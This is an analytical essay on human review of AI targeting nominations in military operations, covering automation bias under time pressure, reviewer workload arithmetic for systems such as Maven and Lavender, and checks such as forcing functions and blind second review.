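Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) studied time pressure in a civilian setting in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their main experiment, 316 people played doctors treating sick aliens for 20 minutes. Each alien had its own symptoms and a list of rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best, another was acceptable, and the rest were wrong.

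Some participants worked alone. Others saw the medicine an AI recommended from the start, with an explanation naming an intermediate symptom that led to that choice. A typical explanation was that the alien had low blood pressure, which a participant could confirm from a single rule. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

Half of the participants had two timers on their screens. One counted down the whole session. The other showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, but participants could take longer. In the table, "poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine, and choosing the acceptable medicine earns half marks for accuracy.

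| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, working alone | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy, with AI advice and explanation | 77% | 74% |
| Seconds per alien, working alone | 86 | 44 |
| Seconds per alien, with AI advice and explanation | 76 | 41 |
| Poor advice followed | 41% | 59% |

The AI helped more under time pressure because hurried people did badly alone. It raised accuracy by 11 points for people without timers and by 23 points for people with them. A commander who needs quick decisions therefore has a good reason to use an aid, even one that is often wrong.

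But hurried people also followed a much larger share of the poor advice, which the small drop in overall accuracy hides. They saw more of it too, because they worked faster. At the average speeds in the table, a participant without timers would see about six pieces of poor advice in 20 minutes and follow two or three of them. With timers, they would see about 12 and follow seven. A strike cell that doubled its pace could have the same problem: more wrong nominations would arrive, and operators would approve a larger share of them.

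The experiment can't show whether the explanations made this better or worse, because every recommendation came with one. Swaroop and colleagues say their explanations were easy to verify, which should have made errors easier to catch. If so, even an explanation that people can check may not protect them when they feel they have no time to check it.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, suggests that habits formed under pressure can persist. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with timers, they stayed fast even in blocks without them. Operators may likewise keep approving quickly on a quiet night after a busy week. In both experiments, people who followed a lot of poor advice early on tended to do so later too.

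### When hurry makes people ignore the aid

Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then gave them more or less time to reconsider. People followed the AI more when they had more time to reconsider. The effect of shortening the time they had to study the problem at the start varied with the task.

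This can be reconciled with the alien puzzles if hurried people tend to keep whichever answer they already have. Swaroop and colleagues describe an AI recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust, and note that people under time pressure may stop adjusting too soon. The anchor was the AI's answer in the puzzles and the participant's own answer in the study by Cao and colleagues. A targeting aid that shows the label together with the image would make the AI's answer the anchor, as in the puzzles.

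A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), fits this account less well. The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a small increase that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). The comparison had 28 participants and doesn't separate good advice from bad. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Time pressure therefore seems to increase reliance in some set-ups and reduce it in others, so an armed force would need to test its own set-up.

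### How many nominations ten people can check

Even operators who want to check every nomination may not have time. If ten reviewers each work a 12-hour shift every day, they have 432 seconds per nomination at 1,000 nominations a day, and about 86 seconds at 5,000.

Suppose also that reading the aid's reason takes 20 seconds, enough for about 80 words, and that checking it against the image and the sources takes another 120. At 1,000 nominations a day, the reviewers can read and check every reason in about a third of their time. At 5,000 a day, reading the reasons takes 100,000 seconds, which leaves 332,000, enough to check about 2,770 nominations, or 55%.

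The table shows how the share changes with the display.

| | 1,000 nominations a day | 5,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| No written reason, 120-second check | All checked | 72% checked |
| 20-second reason, 120-second check | All checked | 55% checked |
| 20-second reason, 60-second check | All checked | All checked |

An explanation that takes time to read but doesn't speed up the check leaves operators worse off than a bare label. In this example, the explanation has to cut the check from 120 seconds to about 92 to make up for the reading time. If it halves the check, the reviewers can cover all 5,000. So a highlight or a source one click away may help much more than a paragraph of prose. Marusich and colleagues found that people took much longer to decide after reading GPT-4o's most insistent explanations, though their times varied widely. The text appeared word by word and timing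 began only once it was complete, so the full delay was longer.

The shortage also lets more errors through. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time, a full check catches 80% of its errors, and reading only the reason catches 30%. At 1,000 nominations a day, 50 are wrong, and reviewers who fully check every nomination approve 10 of them. At 5,000 a day, 250 are wrong. If the reviewers fully check 55% of nominations and read only the reason for the rest, they approve about 106 of the wrong ones. Wrong approvals rise more than tenfold while nominations rise fivefold, even though the aid's accuracy and the catch rate of each kind of review stay the same.

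This assumes that reviewers work for 12 hours without a pause. If briefings, breaks and other duties take half of each shift, they can check only 19% of 5,000 nominations. They could catch more errors by checking the most doubtful nominations first, if something on the display, such as a calibrated confidence score, identifies those correctly.

### Maven's daily targets

The jump from 1,000 to 5,000 comes from published figures for the US military's Maven Smart System. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 once it had them. Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds. These figures measure the system's capacity, not how many nominations people reviewed, how many reviewers there were or how many targets US forces struck.

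Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, and he could see little of why the software had picked them. Manson thinks the pace is eroding people's ability to verify and cross-check, while the military says commanders always make the final decision.

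The targeter approved targets without seeing reasons, but he might have clicked just as fast with a reason beside each one. The vehicle and puzzle experiments give some grounds for expecting that, so his account is weak support for advocates of explanations. It is also unclear whether he was wrong to accept the targets. If nearly all the nominations were good, fast approval may have been reasonable for most of them. And we can't tell from one person's account how common the habit is.

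An article in War on the Rocks takes the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours during the war with Iran and calculates about 86 seconds per decision. The match with the 86 seconds in the invented example is a coincidence. The calculation assumes that a single team decided on every strike in turn. Several teams can work at once, and planners may have examined some of the targets long before the war, so the real time per target could have been much longer. The article makes a stronger point when it warns that "interrogating machine reasoning can consume precisely the time these systems save". This happens in the table when a reason adds reading time and the check takes as long as before.

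At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972, which first reported on Lavender, quoted an officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. In the invented example, an operator could read a reason in that time but not check it.

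A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported a much wider range of vetting times for Gospel and Lavender recommendations, from three minutes to five hours. But the Post's sources also said the military had relaxed the rules for validating a Lavender prediction. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people familiar with the work said the military cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

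The Israeli military denies that machines choose its targets. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools do not decide autonomously. The military called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark", and said the tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20-second accounts.

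The accounts may be describing different steps. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a final approval could be following an analyst who worked on the same person for an hour, or could be the only one who looked. The short approval would worry a commander much less in the first case, but the officer can meet the sign-off requirement either way. Practice may also have differed between units and changed during the war.

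Workload doesn't seem to explain everything. The Israeli military announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or roughly 460 a day since 7 October. The Post says about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. Even if only 30 of them had vetted these targets, on 12-hour shifts, they would have had about 47 minutes for each. This rough estimate leaves out the people Lavender flagged, but it fits Kahn and colleagues' view that the outcome depended heavily on the standards commanders chose. If commanders have dropped a rule requiring corroboration, a better display can't restore it.

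The Post's account also shows that an explanation can exist without reaching the person who needs it. Analysts could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that the person preparing the report always knew either. Someone who doesn't know that software produced a claim has no reason to ask what the software based it on.

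No public record shows how often operators of Maven, Gospel or Lavender rejected wrong nominations, with or without reasons on the screen. The published numbers cover targets processed, strikes carried out and minutes spent. The Post mentions an internal Israeli audit that found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, but the audit tested the software, not the people who accepted its output. In the experiment reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, military participants played drone operators who had 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack. It was designed to study how time pressure affects decisions made with AI, so it leaves open whether seeing the AI's reasons would help people under the same deadlines.

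## Procedures that make operators check before they approve

An armed force can change what operators must do before they approve a nomination without changing the display. For example, it can hide the aid's label until operators have judged the image, or send some cases to a second person. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick decision and make people think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from medicine and aviation and include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative.

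Vasconcelos and colleagues see these steps as another way to change how much effort checking seems to take. If operators have to study the image anyway, they save much less effort by approving without a proper check.

### Judging the image first

The most direct procedure makes operators record "launcher" or "not a launcher" before the aid's answer appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave carbohydrate and flavour figures as its reasons. In about a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate, so it recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

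Some participants saw the recommendation and its reasons immediately. Others were assigned one of three forcing designs. They had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or click a button to get it. Another group had no AI. Results didn't differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the table pools them.

| | No AI | Advice and reasons at once | Forcing designs |
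|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people check the AI's advice before accepting it more than tripled the share of its errors that they corrected. They still did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who never saw its advice.

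Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have led people to make more mistakes when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time on good advice without forcing and about 67% with it. At those rates, with an aid that is right 95% of the time, forcing would prevent about eight wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations and add nearly 50 refusals of real targets. This is a rough estimate from a task about food, but a commander should expect a similar tradeoff.

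Participants also tended to like the effective designs least, and they rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted or preferred their version of the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Operators' complaints are therefore poor evidence that a forcing step has failed.

Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, but the evidence is mixed. The two groups made similar gains in finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong: people who enjoy mental effort improved from 8% to 29%, and the others from 9% to 26%. The groups differed clearly only on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that people in high-stakes jobs may accept such designs more readily because of the type of person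 who does that work. Nobody has tested this on targeting staff.

A newer approach shows only part of the AI's solution, so that people have to work out the rest. In an experiment summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This fits the maze experiments, in which a complete route was quick to check. Hiding half of a source list to make operators think may mostly make the mistake harder for them to find.

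Forcing also fails in some settings. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions of various kinds improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

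Experts who judge first may rely too little on the AI. Le, Miller and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, cite studies in which radiologists who judged an image first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. In a strike cell, the same behavior would leave more launchers unstruck.

Hiding the aid's label changes little when an operator's queue contains only vehicles that the aid has nominated, because the operator already knows its answer. The food experiment didn't have this problem, since its participants chose from about ten ingredients and couldn't guess the hidden recommendation. To hide the answer, designers would have to mix in vehicles that the aid didn't nominate. Adding one for every three nominations would give operators a third more images to judge, though they may also find launchers that the aid missed.

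The benefit may also fade. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions and don't yet know whether it keeps working. A tired operator might enter "launcher" every time just to reach the next screen.

### Evidence for and against, with no verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that decision aids should list the evidence without recommending an answer. Most aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it.

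Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a display with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight = log (how common the feature is if the answer is true ÷ how common it is if the answer is false)

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 90% of launchers and 30% of other vehicles in some area have a long object on the back. That feature's weight is the natural logarithm of 90/30, or about 1.1. Suppose the vehicle is also on a forestry track, and that 5% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles in the collection are on such tracks. The weight for the track is about −1.4. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, the weights add up to about −0.3, which counts slightly against a launcher. An operator would see both weights instead of the label alone.

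In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices.

| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
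| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

In a study of house prices, showing the evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and agreement with right ones by about seven, without taking significantly longer. This is one of the better results for any procedure. If the same rates held for a targeting aid that is right 90% of the time, operators would approve about 21 fewer wrong nominations per 1,000 and refuse about 59 more right ones. The change would be worth making if a wrong strike is more than about three times as bad as a missed target. For an aid that is right 95% of the time, a wrong strike would have to be more than about six times as bad. However, people may behave differently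 with an aid that is usually right, and judging house prices is very different from identifying launchers.

The display fails when the evidence is misleading. For one expensive house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and some of the evidence for "high" was strongly negative. In the smaller follow-up study, in which people explained their choices, every participant wrongly chose "medium". A decoy would mislead an operator in the same way, and so would the old record that lists a school as a barracks.

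Software can also produce such evidence from pictures. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows users the points for and against each diagnosis in images of skin cancer. But weighing several possibilities takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for expert, high-consequence work in which people have time to explore the options. Miller's paper allows that ordinary recommendations may be best for decisions at scale, and a queue of 5,000 nominations requires decisions at scale.

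A lighter version keeps the verdict and adds reasons why it might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing these reasons only when a person's trust is high, on the expectation that this will work better than showing them every time. To do this, a strike cell would need a way to measure trust during a shift. If the reasons appeared with every nomination, operators would probably learn to skip them.

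### Letting operators choose the detail

In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants were no more accurate when they could open the fuller reasoning on demand than when they had a fixed display, either basic or full. Designers might hope that this option would save time.

Participants in Buçinca's food experiment could also choose whether to press the button, yet those who had it corrected more of the AI's errors. This is probably because they could not see the recommendation until they asked for it, so they had to begin with their own judgment. In the vehicle task, the recommendation was already on the screen and only the reasoning was optional. An operator who believes the label has little reason to open the arguments behind it, and would probably open them even less often after a few hundred nominations had turned out well.

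If the detail matters for a type of target, such as buildings in a town, the commander should require the display to show it for every target of that type. This needn't slow operators down, since participants decided faster with the full display than with the basic one.

### Practising on planted errors

Operators seldom learn which of their approvals were wrong, because often nobody inspects a destroyed vehicle. They may also never learn whether a nomination they rejected was correct. Trainers can provide this feedback by planting nominations they know to be wrong and telling operators afterwards which ones they missed. In the legal analysis *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) suggests training operators to spot wrong proposals that come from a known bias in the system. For example, an aid trained on images in which fighters mostly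 belonged to one ethnic group and civilians to another may misclassify civilians of the first group as fighters, so practice cases should include such civilians.

The evidence for relying on training alone is weak. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but their training may not have been the cause. Even with feedback, people followed GPT-4o's bad predictions more often when the predictions came with reasons.

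Too many practice errors can do harm. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 mistakes in 1,000 nominations. If trainers plant 50 more, the share of wrong nominations nearly doubles, and operators who adjust to that higher rate will also refuse more real targets. The students in Dzindolet's experiments lost trust in a reliable aid after seeing it make mistakes. Trainers should therefore tell operators the aid's real error rate and how many errors they have added.

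The effect of a single course will probably wear off, so a unit could keep planting a few errors in live work. This would also test whether operators still look at the images. If an operator rejects 60% of 50 planted errors, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so supervisors would do better to pool the results for a whole unit. The software must also withdraw each planted nomination as soon as the operator has answered, because one left in the system could lead to a strike.

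### A second reviewer who has not seen the first answer

A blind reviewer sees the image and the sources but not the first operator's decision, so cannot rely on it. Reviewing every nomination this way doubles the work. An obvious way to reduce it is to use the second reviewer only when the operator and the aid disagree.

Suppose each case is a yes-or-no identification. The aid is right 90% of the time, the operator alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The operator judges first, without seeing the aid's answer. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

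0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26

Sending that 26% to a second look flags 80% of the aid's errors, because the operator is right on 80% of the cases the aid gets wrong. In 2% of all cases (0.10 × 0.20), both are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, they then give the same wrong one, and the case doesn't get a second look.

The benefit of a second look depends on the second reviewer's accuracy. If the second reviewer is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors, 1,000 cases end with 72 mistakes, compared with 100 for the aid alone. Of those 72, 36 are the aid's own mistakes that remain uncorrected, and 36 are cases where the two people wrongly overrule the aid. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time, perhaps with more time or another sensor, would reduce the total to 33.

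This calculation depends heavily on the aid and the operator making errors independently. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases are decoys that fool both, and that on the other 950 the aid and the operator are accurate enough to reach 90% and 80% overall.

| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | 50 decoys fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 758 |
| Aid wrong, operator right | 80 | 42 |
| Aid right, operator wrong | 180 | 142 |
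| Both wrong | 20 | 58 |
| Share of the aid's errors flagged | 80% | 42% |

The aid and the operator are each as accurate as before, but their disagreements now expose about half as many of the aid's errors. Both are wrong in nearly three times as many cases. The unit would see only that disagreements had fallen from 26% to about 18%, and it could easily mistake that for an improvement.

Showing operators the aid's label first also makes them repeat its mistakes. A blind review can stop being blind over time, for instance if reviewers discuss cases with each other or learn that they only receive disputed ones. A unit can reduce the second risk by sending them some undisputed cases as well.

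A second reviewer who looks at the same picture won't catch a good decoy. Wolf distinguishes a plausibility test, in which the operator looks at some of the aid's data and judges whether the result seems right, from a check of a feature the aid didn't use. The reported check that a person nominated by Lavender was male could reveal that a woman had been wrongly nominated, but not that a man was a civilian. For a suspected launcher, the second reviewer might look for heat or a radar return if the aid used only photographs.

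### Every nomination or only some

Commanders buy targeting aids partly for speed, and these steps reduce it by adding time to the final decision. Much of the time saved remains, though, because the aid still searches thousands of images and finds the vehicles worth examining.

Whether an armed force must take that time is partly a legal question. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify targets. Wolf reads this as allowing them to consider military disadvantages, such as slower operations and escaped targets, but requiring a check when the lives it saves outweigh those disadvantages. The balance depends on how often the aid is wrong. A check that halves the number of wrong nominations prevents 100 mistakes per 1,000 nominations if the aid is wrong 20% of the time, but only five if it is wrong 1% of the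 time. An armed force that has never measured the error rate therefore has little basis for claiming that a check's disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

Time is another reason to use the full procedure selectively. Suppose an ordinary check takes 60 seconds. Under the full procedure, the operator spends 60 seconds judging without the label and another 60 comparing the answers, and a second reviewer spends 120 seconds on the 26% of cases in dispute. The average is about 151 seconds per nomination. Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts without breaks could handle at most about 2,860 nominations a day.

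If 5,000 nominations arrive, applying the full procedure to all of them would require about 1.75 times the available staff. Applying it to 1,000 and the ordinary check to the rest would take about 391,000 of the 432,000 seconds available. With these numbers, the unit could apply the full procedure to a little under 30% of its nominations.

The natural candidates are nominations where civilians may be present and those where the aid is working outside familiar conditions, such as a new region, season or sensor. Mistakes do the most harm in the first group and are probably most common in the second. The rule should apply automatically, because the vehicle experiments suggest that operators won't reliably ask for more detail when the stakes are higher.

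The weak point is deciding which nominations belong in these groups. If the software judged whether civilians may be present using the same old database that lists the school as a barracks, it would not flag the school. Operators would then give it only the quick check, and they might take the absence of a warning as a sign that it was safe to approve. The rule therefore needs a separate source, such as a recent population map, or a cautious default that gives any building in a town the full procedure until someone has confirmed its use. A random sample of the remaining nominations should also get the full procedure, to reveal which kinds of mistake the rule misses.

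A commander who still has too many nominations can also raise the aid's threshold. This shortens the queue and gives operators time to apply the full procedure to the remaining nominations, but they never see the real targets that fall below the threshold. In Wolf's example, a system that proposes only people who show every feature it looks for is wrong in one proposal out of 100 but misses half of the real targets.
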